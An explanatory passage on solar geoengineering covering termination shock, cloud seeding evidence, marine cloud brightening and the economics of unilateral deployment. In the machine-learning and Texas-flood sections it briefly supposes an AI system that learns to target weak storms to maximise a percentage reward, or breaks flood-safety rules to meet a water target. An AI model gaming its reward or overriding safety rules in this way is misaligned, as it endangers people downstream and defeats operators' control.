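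The results were more mixed when the team compared the same years with 2015–2034. Heatwaves became less intense in 25 to 76% of the ocean, depending on the programme, and shorter in 21 to 80%. The largest improvements were in coastal parts of the tropical and South Atlantic, the Indian Ocean and the Arctic. Even with the stronger programme, nearly a quarter of the ocean did not benefit, and heatwaves grew longer and more intense in parts of the North Atlantic, tropical Pacific and Southern Ocean. BGR's *Study Shows That Launching Anti-Solar Spray Into Space Might Solve Heat Waves* wrongly reported these shares of the ocean's area as the size of the reduction.

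The result for the 1.5°C programme is modest partly because the programme aimed for the average temperature of 2020–2039, which is slightly higher than that of the period Kounta and colleagues used as the present. Nobody should expect such a programme to make most of the ocean cooler than it is now.

### Compared with what?

Researchers can measure the effects of SAI against a warmer world without it, today's climate, or a world that has cut its emissions. The same simulation can look like a success or a failure depending on which comparison they choose. For example, if warming makes a region wetter and SAI removes the extra rain, the region has lost rain compared with the warmer world but may have lost none compared with today.

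Researchers studying the Arctic have disagreed about what baseline to use when judging the risks of solar geoengineering. Müller, Kim and colleagues (2024) simulated reflecting sunlight in a world with very high emissions and reported a higher risk of Arctic wildfires and thawing permafrost than in a world with lower emissions. In *Informative risk analyses of radiative forcing geoengineering require proper counterfactuals*, Lee, Diamond and colleagues objected that the right comparison was the same high-emissions world without the intervention. They argued that Müller's own results showed a lower risk against that baseline, and that the study had tested too few ways of reflecting sunlight to support a general conclusion. Müller and colleagues published a reply.

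The two findings are compatible, because SAI can be better than unchecked warming and worse than cutting emissions. Like Lee and colleagues, the Royal Society generally compares the risks of SAI with those of warming without it. That comparison makes sense for a government in 2050 that cannot undo past emissions. Critics object that almost any intervention looks good beside a very hot world, and that the comparison can treat emissions cuts as no longer possible. A government choosing its policy now should include emissions cuts in the comparison.

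An invented example shows how the baseline changes who counts as harmed. The figures are wheat harvests in tonnes per hectare.

| Country | Today | Warmer world | Emissions cuts | SAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, already hot | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| B, cold | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| C, loses rain under SAI | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

Whether stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) harms a country depends on what it is compared with. In a hypothetical case with three countries, SAI helps country A and harms B and C compared with the warmer world they would otherwise face. Compared with today's climate, it helps B and harms A and C, and compared with emissions cuts, it harms all three. Country B might demand compensation for losing a longer growing season, while A could reply that B was never entitled to the benefits of global warming. Estimating the harvests with a climate model would not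 settle that argument. The countries would also disagree about the estimates, since natural variation makes it hard to prove what caused a bad harvest.

Anyone who programmes an algorithm to limit harm must also choose a baseline. Kravitz and colleagues measured success against the climate of 2020, while Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold's proposed reward used pre-industrial conditions. In the invented example, an algorithm that maximised the total harvest would rank SAI (8.5) above the warmer world (8.3) but below emissions cuts (9.0). An algorithm required to leave no country worse off would reject SAI under all three comparisons, because country C is worse off in each.

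## What happens if the cooling stops suddenly

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) only masks warming, so if the flights stopped, the masked warming would return. Researchers call this rebound "termination shock" when it is large and fast.

According to *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018), stopping solar geoengineering would cause a termination shock only if the cooling was substantial, ended suddenly and did not resume for many months. Winding a programme down slowly or restarting it in time would therefore avoid the shock.

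### How fast one degree would come back

Temperature responds to a change in forcing at two speeds. The land, the air and the top of the ocean adjust within a few years, while the deep ocean takes centuries. Parker and Irvine cite climate-model results in which about a quarter of the eventual warming from a sudden change in forcing appears within a year, half within ten years and three-quarters within a hundred. A formula with two timescales, fitted to those three figures, gives:

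*share of the warming after t years = 0.46 × (1 − e^(−t/1.3)) + 0.54 × (1 − e^(−t/130))*

Forty-six percent of the response has a timescale of 1.3 years, and the other 54% has a timescale of 130 years. The haze also clears gradually, with about 37% left a year after the last flight and 14% after two years.

If SAI is masking 1°C of warming when it stops, how much of that warming returns in the first decade depends on how long the programme has run. After centuries at a steady dose, the deep ocean has cooled too, and it keeps the surface cool long after the haze has gone. If the dose has grown steadily for only 50 years, the deep ocean has barely cooled, so most of the warming returns quickly.

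| | Warming after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden stop after centuries at a steady dose | 0.10°C | 0.44°C | 0.50°C |
| Sudden stop after a 50-year build-up | 0.17°C | 0.77°C | 0.83°C |
| 50-year phase-out after a 50-year build-up | None | 0.01°C | 0.07°C |

The second row is more realistic for this century because nobody has started the cooling yet. Any warming from greenhouse gases in the same years is additional. By comparison, Parker and Irvine note that warming peaks at around 0.5°C per decade with very high emissions and around 0.2°C per decade with deep emissions cuts.

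They use that lower rate to work out how slowly a programme would have to end. Limiting the extra warming to 0.2°C per decade means taking 50 years to phase out each degree of cooling, so ending a programme that offset 2°C of warming would take a century. In the calculation above, the phase-out stays just within that limit, and nearly 0.3°C of the cooling remains on the day of the last flight.

Parker and Irvine use the same limit to estimate how much cooling a programme could provide before a sudden stop became dangerous. Their estimate is 0.4°C, because about half of the warming returns within a decade. For a programme built up over 50 years, the threshold would be nearer 0.25°C, because more of the warming returns early. Smith and Wagner's proposed fleet would pass that threshold within fifteen years of its first flight. Until then, operators who discovered a serious side effect could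 simply stop, so it is wrong to claim that SAI can never be stopped once it has begun.

### How fast species would have to move

As a region warms, the temperatures a species is used to move towards the poles or uphill. The speed at which they move, called climate velocity, is:

*climate velocity = warming per year ÷ change in temperature per kilometre*

If a plain warms by 0.08°C a year, and the temperature falls by 0.008°C with each kilometre towards the pole, a species has to move 10 km a year to stay in the same climate. On a mountainside, where the temperature changes over a much shorter distance, it would have to move far less. In much of the tropics, temperatures vary so little from place to place that a species would have to travel a long way to find somewhere cooler.

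In 2018, Christopher Trisos and colleagues calculated these speeds for a programme that released 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year at the equator from 2020 until an abrupt stop in 2070. They assumed moderate greenhouse gas emissions. By Reflective's figures, that dose would cool the planet by less than a degree. Across four climate models, the median speed in the ten years after the stop was 10.4 km a year on land and 12.8 km a year in the ocean. Both are more than two and a half times the speeds the same models projected without SAI.

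Few animals could keep up. Birds, reptiles and mammals have so far shifted their ranges by an average of 1.7 km a year in response to climate change, according to the University of Maryland's *Unsustained Geoengineering Could Have Animals ‘Running’ for Their Lives*. After a sudden stop, climates would shift faster than the average pace at which 93% of mammal species in the Americas can spread. Trisos expected amphibians, corals and fish to suffer most. On 29% of the world's land, suitable temperatures and suitable rainfall would also move in sharply different directions, both at least twice as fast as without SAI, so a species that followed one would lose the other.

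These speeds measure how much change species would face. Trisos and colleagues did not estimate how many species would die out, and some could survive where they are if they can tolerate more heat. They chose a sudden start and a sudden stop to find the upper end of the risk, and Trisos cautioned that neither may be likely.

### The case that a long stop is avoidable

Studies of termination shock have mostly simulated a permanent stop without asking what would cause it. Parker and Irvine looked at the causes and concluded that a shock was much less likely than earlier work had assumed.

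Their argument starts from the time available to resume injection. If the haze decays with a one-year timescale, 92% of the droplets remain a month after the last flight, and half are gone only after more than eight months. In the calculation for a programme built up over 50 years, six months without flights would bring back only about 0.05°C of warming. Anyone who resumed injection within that time could prevent most of the warming, although they would have to release more gas than usual for a while to rebuild the haze. Marine cloud brightening would leave much less time, because its particles last only days.

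An attacker would therefore have to disable most of the fleet and keep it out of action. Parker and Irvine expect a large programme to use hundreds of aircraft based around the world, which would be hard to destroy at once, though they accept that a cyberattack might conceivably disable the whole system. Even then, any country with spare aircraft could take over.

Lack of money is also unlikely to cause a sudden stop. Parker and Irvine assumed a cost of $50 billion in the first year after a disaster. The combined output of the world's twenty largest economies would have to fall by more than 90% before that cost exceeded 1% of it. By comparison, Europe's output fell by 21% in the Second World War. Their cost assumption now looks low, but even at $70 billion a year, close to the highest recent estimates for one degree of cooling, output would still have to fall by nearly 90%.

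Governments might also stop SAI deliberately, for example after a drought they blamed on it. Parker and Irvine think most opponents would prefer a gradual phase-out, much as people who object to a nuclear power station want engineers to close it safely. A government that wanted an immediate stop would have to prevent every other capable country from continuing. This makes a shock less likely, but it also means poor countries harmed by the programme might have no way to end it. The fear of a shock would strengthen the case for continuing and complicate any decision to switch off an AI system that ran the flights.

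### What that case assumes

The argument depends on having spare aircraft ready before anything goes wrong. Smith and Wagner allow seven years to develop a suitable tanker, so nobody could design and build a replacement fleet in the few months available. The argument also depends on several countries being able to deploy. Parker and Irvine acknowledge that fewer countries could take over if SAI proves much more expensive or difficult than they assumed. They add that people might fail to build a resilient system even if they could, and cite the New Orleans floods and the Fukushima nuclear accident as cases where people took too few precautions.

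Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, think governments are quite likely to fail to restart stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) in time. They point to the Covid-19 pandemic, when economists estimated that another 3 billion vaccine doses would bring $17.4 trillion in benefits and cost at most $120 billion, yet production remained far too low. Since governments missed such a good bargain during an emergency, they may not restart SAI in time just because they can afford it. Backup aircraft would also be easy to cut from budgets because they would sit idle for years.

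The disagreement is mainly about how governments behave. Parker and Irvine show that a few powerful countries could afford to protect a programme, but Tang and Kemp give reasons to doubt that those countries would keep protecting it for decades. Neither paper estimates the probability of a shock.

### A second catastrophe on top of the first

Some disasters could stop the flights and also destroy the means to restart them. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes a scenario in which SAI is masking a large amount of warming while emissions continue. A pandemic or nuclear war then kills much of the population and ends SAI everywhere. As the haze clears, the survivors face a temperature rise of several degrees in a decade.

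The main danger is a food shortage. After the first disaster, the survivors would probably live in farming communities with little fuel, fertiliser or trade. People have farmed under such conditions for most of history, but in a fairly stable climate. With rapid warming, a crop that suited a valley one year might fail there a few years later. Farmers would no longer have forecasts to help them choose crops, and might not have the right seeds even if they knew what to plant.

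The first disaster would have to be enormous to stop a programme run by a broad coalition. Baum and colleagues judge that neither world war would have been enough, because major industrial countries survived both with their technology intact. A smaller disaster could stop a programme run by one country, but the rest of the world would then be better able to cope or to take over the flights.

If a nuclear war stopped SAI, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight while its haze was still in place, so temperatures would first fall sharply. They would then rise quickly as the smoke and haze cleared. When Tang and Kemp reviewed the research in 2021, they found no study that had modelled the two effects together.

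Baum and colleagues say they cannot rule out human extinction. They call this part of their work exploratory because almost nobody had studied how a collapsed society would cope with rapid warming.

### SAI as a latent risk

Tang and Kemp examined more broadly how SAI could contribute to global catastrophic risk, which they define as a risk that could plausibly kill 10 to 25% of the world's people and disrupt at least one critical global system, such as food supply. They found no known direct effect of SAI on ecosystems that came close to this, but they could not rule out an unknown one.

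Their largest concern is latent risk, a danger that lies dormant until something else sets it off. SAI would make the most likely climate outcomes milder but some unlikely ones much worse, because any disaster large enough to stop the flights would also bring back the warming that SAI had been masking.

A solar storm as strong as the Carrington Event of 1859 could stop the cooling suddenly by damaging power grids, satellites and aircraft electronics in many countries at once. Repairs could take months or years, and the same storm could disable backup aircraft kept in other countries. Published estimates of the chance of such a storm in a given decade range from 0.46% to about 20%, which is too wide to give much guidance on how much protection to build.

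A phase-out slow enough to avoid termination shock would also take several decades, during which something else, such as a nuclear war, could cause a shock. Tang and Kemp cite one model that puts the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9% a year. If that figure were right and stayed constant, the chance over a 50-year phase-out would be about 36%. The chance of termination shock would be lower, because another country might keep the aircraft flying, and because less warming would be left to return if the war came late in the phase-out.

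### How much the evidence supports

Physics and climate models give strong reasons to expect rapid warming if a large programme stopped and did not restart. The models also give reason to expect severe harm to wildlife, but the effects on people are much less certain. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about how serious and how manageable a termination shock would be, with global societal collapse at one end of the range.

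Extinction remains speculative. It would require a programme that masks a great deal of warming, a disaster that ends the flights everywhere, no restart for years, and then food production failing in every surviving community. Nobody has produced a credible probability for that sequence.

Tang and Kemp also limit their warning. They conclude that latent risk matters only for the largest programmes and the worst disasters, and that a small, well-coordinated use of SAI would carry negligible risk. But they consider this scenario optimistic. They think governments are most likely to turn to SAI when warming is already extreme and cooperation has broken down, which is when a programme would be large and poorly protected.

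Baum and colleagues add that a double catastrophe is not by itself a reason to reject SAI, because unchecked warming might also destroy civilisation. In simplified form, the extra danger from SAI is:

*added risk = chance of a disaster that stops SAI everywhere × added chance that the survivors never recover*

With invented values of 5% and 2%, the added risk is 0.1%. SAI would then make the permanent loss of civilisation less likely only if it cut the risk from warming by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody knows the added risk or the reduction well enough to say which is larger. Cutting emissions would lower both the risk from warming and the risk SAI adds, because there would be less warming and less for SAI to offset.

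## Cloud seeding and cloud brightening: what changing clouds can do

The effects of changing clouds pass within hours or days, whereas a stratospheric programme would commit people for decades. Governments already seed clouds routinely, so researchers have measured the effects, which are real but small. Marine cloud brightening could have much larger effects, though most of the evidence for them comes from models.

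### How seeding makes a cloud rain

A cloud can hold a lot of water but produce no rain if its droplets are too small to fall. Seeding makes some of them grow. *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, describes two ways to do this.

In cold clouds, droplets often stay liquid well below 0°C, or "supercooled", because they have no suitable particle to freeze on. To seed these clouds, an aircraft or a mountainside generator releases a smoke of silver iodide particles. Their crystal structure is close to that of ice, so droplets freeze around them. Ice takes up water vapour more readily than liquid water does, so the ice crystals grow while the droplets around them shrink. Eventually the crystals are heavy enough to fall as snow, or as rain if they melt on the way down.

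Warm clouds contain no ice, so aircraft release salt particles instead. Salt attracts water and produces a few unusually large droplets. These fall faster than the small ones, collide with them and merge until they become raindrops.

Both methods need a cloud that already contains water but turns it into rain inefficiently, so seeding does little in a drought with clear skies. GAO reports that scientists understand the process reasonably well for winter clouds over mountains, but much less for summer clouds.

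### The Idaho experiment

Scientists discovered in the 1940s that they could make cloud water freeze. By 1978 the US government was spending about $68 million a year on weather modification, in 2024 prices. The results were inconclusive because nobody could tell how much snow a seeded cloud would have produced without seeding, so the government cut the funding in the 1980s.

In 2017, researchers got round this problem by seeding clouds in a recognisable pattern. Their experiment, SNOWIE, ran from January to March over the Payette basin in Idaho. An aircraft flew back and forth across the wind and burned silver iodide flares, and the wind carried the smoke away in a zigzag. *A Transformational Approach to Winter Orographic Weather Modification Research* (Tessendorf, French and colleagues, 2019) lists the flares on board, which together held just over 1 kg of silver iodide. A second aircraft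 flew through the plume to measure droplets and ice, two mobile radars scanned the clouds from mountain ridges, and 12 sensitive gauges recorded the snow.

EARTH Magazine's *From silver to snow* explains that supercooled droplets are so small that they barely show up on radar, whereas growing ice crystals return a much stronger signal. On several flights, zigzag lines of strong echoes appeared downwind of the aircraft. Natural snow does not fall in the pattern of a flight path, so this is very good evidence that the seeding caused the snow. *Precipitation formation from orographic cloud seeding* (2018), which reported the first results, traced the process from silver iodide to snow but did not estimate how much water it produced.

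Friedrich, Ikeda and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying snowfall from orographic cloud seeding*, made that estimate for three days. They removed every echo outside the seeding lines by hand and converted the rest into snowfall with a standard formula:

*echo strength = a × (snowfall rate)^b*

The values of *a* and *b* depend on the kind of snow, so for each day the team chose those that best matched the gauges. They then tried many other plausible values to see how far off the total could be.

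| Date in 2017 | Minutes of seeding | Water produced (cubic metres) | Plausible range | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 January | 20 | 123,000 | 79,000 to 194,000 | 0.05 mm |
| 20 January | 86 | 241,000 | 180,000 to 437,000 | 0.13 mm |
| 31 January | 24 | 340,000 | 187,000 to 480,000 | 0.14 mm |

Together, the three flights produced snow containing about 700,000 cubic metres of water, enough to fill about 280 Olympic swimming pools. But each day's snow fell over roughly 2,000 square kilometres, so it would have melted into a layer about as thick as a sheet of paper.

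Friedrich and colleagues chose times with little or no natural snow so that they could separate seeded snow from natural snow. Even so, the signal was close to the limit of what the gauges could detect. On 31 January, one gauge recorded an extra 0.25 mm as the seeding lines passed, while another at the same site recorded no noticeable increase. The SNOWIE team also did not randomize which clouds it seeded. The experiment shows that seeding can produce snow, but we can't tell from three selected days how much it would add over a winter.

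### How much a season of seeding adds

GAO found estimates of the extra rain or snow from cloud seeding ranging from 0 to 20%. Katja Friedrich, who led the Idaho calculation, gave a wider range for snow, 0 to 50%, in a CU Boulder article (2020).

Results from the best-designed trials fall near the bottom of these ranges. In Wyoming, researchers randomly chose which storms to seed and found an average increase of 3% over 118 cases, which they could not distinguish from zero. A study of North Dakota's programme from 1977 to 2018 also reported an average of 3%, but seven of its nine comparisons were inconclusive.

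Much of the difficulty in detecting seeding's effect comes from natural variation in snowfall. Suppose snowfall typically varies by 50% from one storm to the next and seeding adds 5%. By the rough rule used earlier for regional rainfall, researchers would need (2 × 50 ÷ 5)² = 400 seeded storms to detect the effect, even if they knew the average snowfall from unseeded storms exactly. They can reduce that number by comparing each seeded area with a similar unseeded one nearby, but such areas become harder to find as seeding spreads.

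Commercial incentives weaken the evidence. People GAO interviewed said that some contracts pay by the flight without requiring independent evaluation, and that operators who assess their own work have an interest in good results. In 2026, GAO also found gaps in the US government's records of weather modification, because operators may report inconsistently or not at all, according to E&E News' *NOAA must ramp up oversight of weather modification, GAO says*.

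### The national programmes

Governments have spent heavily on cloud seeding even though its results are uncertain. GAO identified 39 countries that had seeded clouds, studied seeding or done other weather modification since 2020. China has the largest programme, which reportedly cost $2 billion between 2014 and 2021. It uses aircraft, drones, rockets and cannon to bring rain, suppress hail, fight wildfires and clear polluted air. In 2020 the Chinese government announced that it would develop the ability to modify weather over half of its land by 2025. That area is about 1% of the Earth's surface, and covering it would take many separate local operations.

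The United Arab Emirates is known for its cloud seeding research, and its programme has reportedly awarded $22.5 million in grants since 2016. It tests salt particles and electrically charged particles, some released from drones. Saudi Arabia reported spending over $256 million on operations in the first year of its programme. GAO did not check these figures or treat spending as evidence that seeding works.

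### Choosing clouds with machine learning

Choosing which cloud to seed, and when, requires forecasting, so machine learning seems well suited to the task. A good target contains plenty of supercooled water, but radar detects that water poorly, and weather models don't reliably predict where it will be or how long it will stay liquid. A neural network trained on past flights could identify promising clouds from satellite images and temperature readings, then recommend a time and flight path that would make the snow fall in the intended valley.

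There is little published evidence that this works better than a human forecaster. GAO says that conventional weather models and radar software are in regular use, while specialised seeding models are still in development or rarely used. Clark (2026) mentions in passing, in *Engineer Says 'It's Critically Important' The US Invests Heavily In Weather Modification*, that China uses AI to evaluate seeding.

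The main obstacle is a lack of reliable training data. To learn which clouds respond to seeding, an AI system needs thousands of examples marked as successes or failures, but for most past flights nobody knows whether the seeding worked. Operators' own reports tend to be optimistic, so a system trained on them would overestimate how well seeding works. One remedy would be to have the system pick the clouds and then seed a random selection of them.

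The system would also need a sensible measure of success. In an example from GAO, seeding raises one storm's rainfall from 0.1 to 0.3 inches and another's from 1 to 1.2. Both storms gain 0.2 inches, but the increase is 200% for the first and 20% for the second. A system rewarded for the percentage increase would learn to target weak storms.

### What Rainmaker says it has done

Rainmaker (2026), a Californian start-up that seeds clouds from drones, announced in April that it had found 82 radar signatures of seeding in Oregon and Utah, which it said corresponded to 143 million gallons of water (about 540,000 cubic metres). That is less than the Idaho team measured from three flights, although Rainmaker says this is probably only a small part of what it produced.

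The company also described itself as the first to measure and validate the results of seeding. This is doubtful, because Idaho Power, an investor-owned utility, paid for the seeding aircraft in SNOWIE, and its staff co-wrote the 2020 paper.

Rainmaker's *Validation Report* (2026) describes seven drone missions over Alaska's Kenai Peninsula on 22 and 23 August. The company estimates that they produced 45 to 65 acre-feet of water (about 55,000 to 80,000 cubic metres), using a method similar to the one Friedrich and colleagues developed. The method is sound in principle, but Rainmaker found its seeding signatures while natural rain or snow was still falling, which makes them harder to separate from the natural precipitation. The company also published the report on its own website the day after the last flight. Independent researchers would need to repeat the analysis before anyone could treat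 the results as equal to those from Idaho.

Inc. Russia reports that Rainmaker has raised $100 million from investors and will spend most of it on research into questions such as which clouds to seed and how much silver iodide to use. Rainmaker expects its water to be cheaper than desalinated water by the coming winter, but this is the company's own forecast about a product it sells.

### The Texas floods of July 2025

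On 4 July 2025, deadly flooding on the Guadalupe River hit Kerr County, Texas. The company Rainmaker had seeded clouds in the region two days earlier, and people on social media blamed it. Some shared an official map of a seeding project just south of the county. The map was genuine, but that project had been running since 1997, according to EBU Spotlight's *Questions raised over role of cloud seeding in deadly Texas floods*.

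Rainmaker's seeding operation on 2 July was small. The Star's *Blame it on the rainmaker* (2025) reports that the flight released 70 grams of silver iodide about 160 km from the flood site. Four of the flares used in Idaho contain roughly that much silver iodide. The company's chief executive, Augustus Doricko, told Insurance Journal (2025) that the flight lasted 20 minutes and that the company suspended operations the same day because the air was unusually moist. Czopek's *Naturally occurring rainfall caused deadly Texas flooding, not a corporation’s cloud seeding* (2025) reports that the two seeded clouds had gone by 4 p.m.

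Much of this account comes from Rainmaker, but the meteorologists' argument does not rely on the company's word. The remnants of Tropical Storm Barry had brought an enormous amount of moisture into Texas, and silver iodide cannot create moisture. One meteorologist quoted by DW, the German broadcaster, put the water involved at 4 trillion gallons, or about 15 billion cubic metres. If the Texas flight had worked as well as the most productive flight in Idaho, it would have produced about 1/45,000 of that water, two days too early. Science Feedback's *Texas floods not caused by cloud seeding or dam release* reports that scientists put the effect of seeding at effectively zero. According to Clark's article, Texas's regulator also found that Rainmaker had not contributed to the flooding.

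Seeding a storm that is already dangerous would still be reckless, because even a little extra rain could fall on saturated ground. Most American states with seeding programmes therefore require operators to stop when floods threaten. Any automated system that schedules flights would need the same rule, and it should not be able to break that rule to meet its target for extra water.

### Disputes over stolen rain

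Governments have also accused each other of taking rain. In 2018 an Iranian general said that Israel was stealing Iran's clouds, and the head of forecasting at Iran's weather service replied that this was impossible. GAO lists both countries as having recent seeding programmes.

Clouds constantly form and evaporate as air rises and sinks, and most of the moisture in the air passes overhead without falling. The accusation wrongly assumes that a cloud carries a fixed load of water, so that whatever falls in one country is lost to the next. The Idaho measurements suggest that seeding removes little of the moisture in the air. On the most productive day, the seeding lines covered about 1,000 square kilometres at their widest, so 340,000 cubic metres of snow amounts to 0.34 mm of water from the air above that area. If the winter air held 10 mm of water in total, which is a reasonable assumption,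 seeding took about 3% of it. The air on either side lost nothing, and the seeded air could pick up more moisture further on.

A small loss downwind is therefore possible, but a single operation could not cause a neighbour's drought. Researchers do not know whether seeding typically reduces rain or snow downwind. Some of the studies GAO reviewed found slightly more outside the target area, and others suggested slightly less. Nobody has measured how a programme as large as China's affects the countries downwind, and the natural variation that makes the benefits of seeding hard to detect would also obscure any losses.

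States along the Colorado River have so far cooperated on cloud seeding. Downstream states help pay for seeding in the mountains upstream because they expect it to put more water in the river. Better measurements could make cooperation harder, since researchers told GAO that communities may claim the water they paid for once someone can calculate how much seeding added.

### Why smaller droplets make a brighter cloud

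Marine cloud brightening uses salt to give a cloud more and smaller droplets. Centre for Climate Repair's *Marine Cloud Brightening*, a page from a Cambridge research group that is developing sprayers, calls the result the Twomey effect. Dividing the same water among twice as many droplets shrinks each droplet's radius by about a fifth but increases their combined cross-section by 26%, so they intercept more light. A common approximation for how much sunlight a cloud reflects is:

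*share reflected = optical depth ÷ (optical depth + 7.7)*

A cloud that reflects half the sunlight has an optical depth of 7.7. Doubling the number of droplets raises this to 9.7, and the cloud reflects about 56% of the sunlight.

The calculation assumes that the cloud keeps all its water, but it may not. Smaller droplets evaporate more easily when dry air mixes in, so the cloud may become thinner and lose some of the added brightness. The particles also have to be the right size. According to The Week's *Brightening clouds with salt could reduce global warming*, particles that are too large soak up moisture before smaller droplets can form, while those that are too small may not form droplets at all.

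Accidental experiments show that pollution can brighten clouds. After a global rule cut the sulphur in ship fuel in 2020, the bright tracks that ships leave in clouds fell to a record low, according to OKDiario's *The sky could become a climate shield*. Deliberate outdoor tests have been limited to small trials, such as those in Australia and California. In Britain, the REFLECT project, led by the University of Manchester, is testing particles in a three-storey steel chamber and will not spray outdoors before 2028.

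### When brightening stops working

Some researchers hope that brightening could protect a single region from heat without changing the whole climate. *Diminished efficacy of regional marine cloud brightening in a warmer world* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a climate model by brightening clouds over the North Pacific to cool the western United States. In today's climate, brightening a distant area in the middle latitudes reduced the relative risk of dangerous summer heat by 55%, while brightening a subtropical area closer to the coast reduced it by 16%. The distant brightening was more effective because its cooling reached the target through winds and ocean currents.

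The team then repeated the test in the warmer climate expected by mid-century. The same spraying barely reduced heat stress in the western United States, and in some cases made it worse there and elsewhere. Wan and colleagues suspect this is because the Atlantic current that carries heat north responds differently to brightening in a warmer climate. This explanation is tentative, and they used only one model.

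The result is a particular problem for automatic control, because a feedback controller of the kind tested for SAI relies on a larger dose causing more cooling. If the effect reversed, the controller would respond to the extra heat by increasing the spraying, which would make the region hotter still. Someone would have to notice the reversal, and natural variation could hide it for years.

### How far the effects could reach

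Brightening on a larger scale could change the weather on other continents. One simulation described by The Week brightened clouds over four regions of the eastern Pacific every year from 2020 to 2100. Global rainfall stayed about the same, but the United States became hotter and drier than it is now, while India, Australia, the Amazon and the Sahel became cooler and wetter.

A shorter programme might also have distant effects. In a 2026 study, Wan and another team simulated brightening clouds over the south-east Pacific to weaken El Niño, which disrupts weather around the world. According to Down To Earth's *Seeding clouds with seawater could change Earth’s weather*, they checked the idea against the Australian bushfires of 2019 and 2020, whose smoke had brightened clouds over the same ocean. In simulations of two past El Niños, brightening reduced the warming and the extra rain if it began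 early enough. It could also bring on the opposite phase, La Niña, sooner than usual, which might be unwelcome in countries that suffer in La Niña years.

Cooling the whole planet would take much more. Sunlight reaches the Earth at an average of about 340 watts per square metre, so a cloud that reflects an extra 6% of it sends back about 20 watts per square metre. One degree of cooling needs a global average of about 1.3 watts per square metre, which means brightening 1.3 ÷ 20, or about 6.5%, of the Earth's surface. That is 33 million square kilometres, an area larger than Africa. This assumes suitable clouds are always present, but clouds come and go, so real fleets would have to cover more ocean. Physics does not rule out such a project, though it would be a huge undertaking.

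Cloud seeding could not be scaled up in this way. It mostly changes where and when some water falls, and evaporation returns much of that water to the air. Even a programme covering half of China would leave the planet's energy balance almost unchanged. An AI system running seeding flights could waste money or add slightly to a local flood, whereas one running cloud-brightening sprayers across the Pacific could, if the simulations are right, alter the chances of drought and flood on several continents within a year.

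## Why one actor might deploy against the wishes of others

A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but shares the benefit with the whole world, so every government has a reason to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) creates the opposite problem, because if one country could afford to cool the planet by itself, it could choose the temperature for everyone, including people who wanted no cooling. Unilateral deployment means deployment by one actor without the consent of the others affected.

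Researchers disagree about how likely one actor is to deploy against the wishes of others. No government has yet faced the choice, so researchers base their arguments on economic theory, probability and comparisons with other international disputes.

### When one country would pay for everyone

Barrett (2008), in *The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering*, reduced a government's decision to one comparison:

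*a country deploys alone if its own benefit > the cost of the whole programme*

The test does not include other countries' gains and losses. If several countries pass it, each would prefer another to pay, but Barrett expected one of them to go ahead.

Barrett cited estimates that solar geoengineering would cost $1 billion to $8 billion a year and that climate change would cost the United States about $2.5 billion a year. The United States would therefore gain by acting alone if deployment cost $1 billion a year, but not if it cost $8 billion. Smith has since put the cost higher, at about $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling, and many economists now put the damage from warming far above the figure Barrett used.

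A group of countries might share the cost of a programme that is too expensive for any one of them. Suppose a programme costs $18 billion a year and is worth $12 billion a year to one country and $9 billion to another. Neither would pay for it alone, but together they would gain $3 billion a year. Each would join only if it expected the other to join, so they could end up with a shared programme or none.

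The climatologist Michael MacCracken doubted that a coalition would hold together for long enough. Barrett replied that warming would return quickly if the programme stopped, so any country with a reason to join would have at least as good a reason to stay. He also saw that this incentive to continue makes a promise of temporary cooling hard to believe. If the cooling worked well, governments would feel less pressure to cut emissions and so would still need it.

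Barrett compared two earlier decisions that carried some risk for the whole world. The countries behind the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator in Europe, decided for themselves to build it, despite speculation that it might create something that would destroy the Earth. The World Health Organization asked its 190 members in 1998 whether to destroy the last known stocks of smallpox virus. Most of those that replied said yes, but Russia and later the United States, which held the stocks, wanted to keep them. The members agreed to a delay for research, and the two countries kept the virus. Barrett thought solar geoengineering was more like the collider, because no institution had set out what countries could do.

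### Greenfinger

The actor might also be a private person. In 2008 the political scientist David Victor coined the name "Greenfinger", after the James Bond villain Goldfinger, for a rich individual who appoints himself protector of the planet and pays to cool it. In *On the Regulation of Geo-engineering*, Victor argued that the world would soon need norms for deployment. Such norms are usually set by treaty, but he doubted that treaties would work.

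Barrett's comparison also applies to Greenfinger, the billionaire who acts alone, but the benefit is whatever that person cares about, such as saving coral reefs or being remembered. Estimates of national damage therefore can't show whether a billionaire would act.

A "Greenfinger", a very rich person acting alone, might be able to pay about $34 billion for Smith and Wagner's fifteen-year programme, but not the roughly $900 billion that fifty years of cooling by one degree would cost. The aircraft would also have to use airfields that governments control. A Greenfinger would more plausibly start the cooling and leave governments to decide whether to continue it, or pay a willing government to start it.

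### The free driver

Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, examined what happens when cooling is so cheap that its cost hardly matters. Countries would want different amounts because their climates and economies differ. Each could add cooling but, he assumed, could not easily remove what another had added. The country that wants the most cooling, which he called the free driver, would then set the level for everyone.

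Suppose five countries of equal size want 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5°C of cooling. If the fourth cools the planet by 0.8°C, the first three already have more cooling than they want, but the fifth adds another 0.7°C. The others can respond only by stopping their own flights, and the planet still ends up 1.5°C cooler.

To compare the results, suppose each country's loss is the square of the gap between the cooling it gets and the cooling it wants:

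*loss = (actual cooling − preferred cooling)²*

| Cooling the country wants | Loss with no cooling | Loss at 0.4°C | Loss at 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2°C | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.69 |
| 0.4°C | 0.16 | 0.00 | 1.21 |
| 0.5°C | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.8°C | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| 1.5°C | 2.25 | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| Total | 3.34 | 1.42 | 4.39 |

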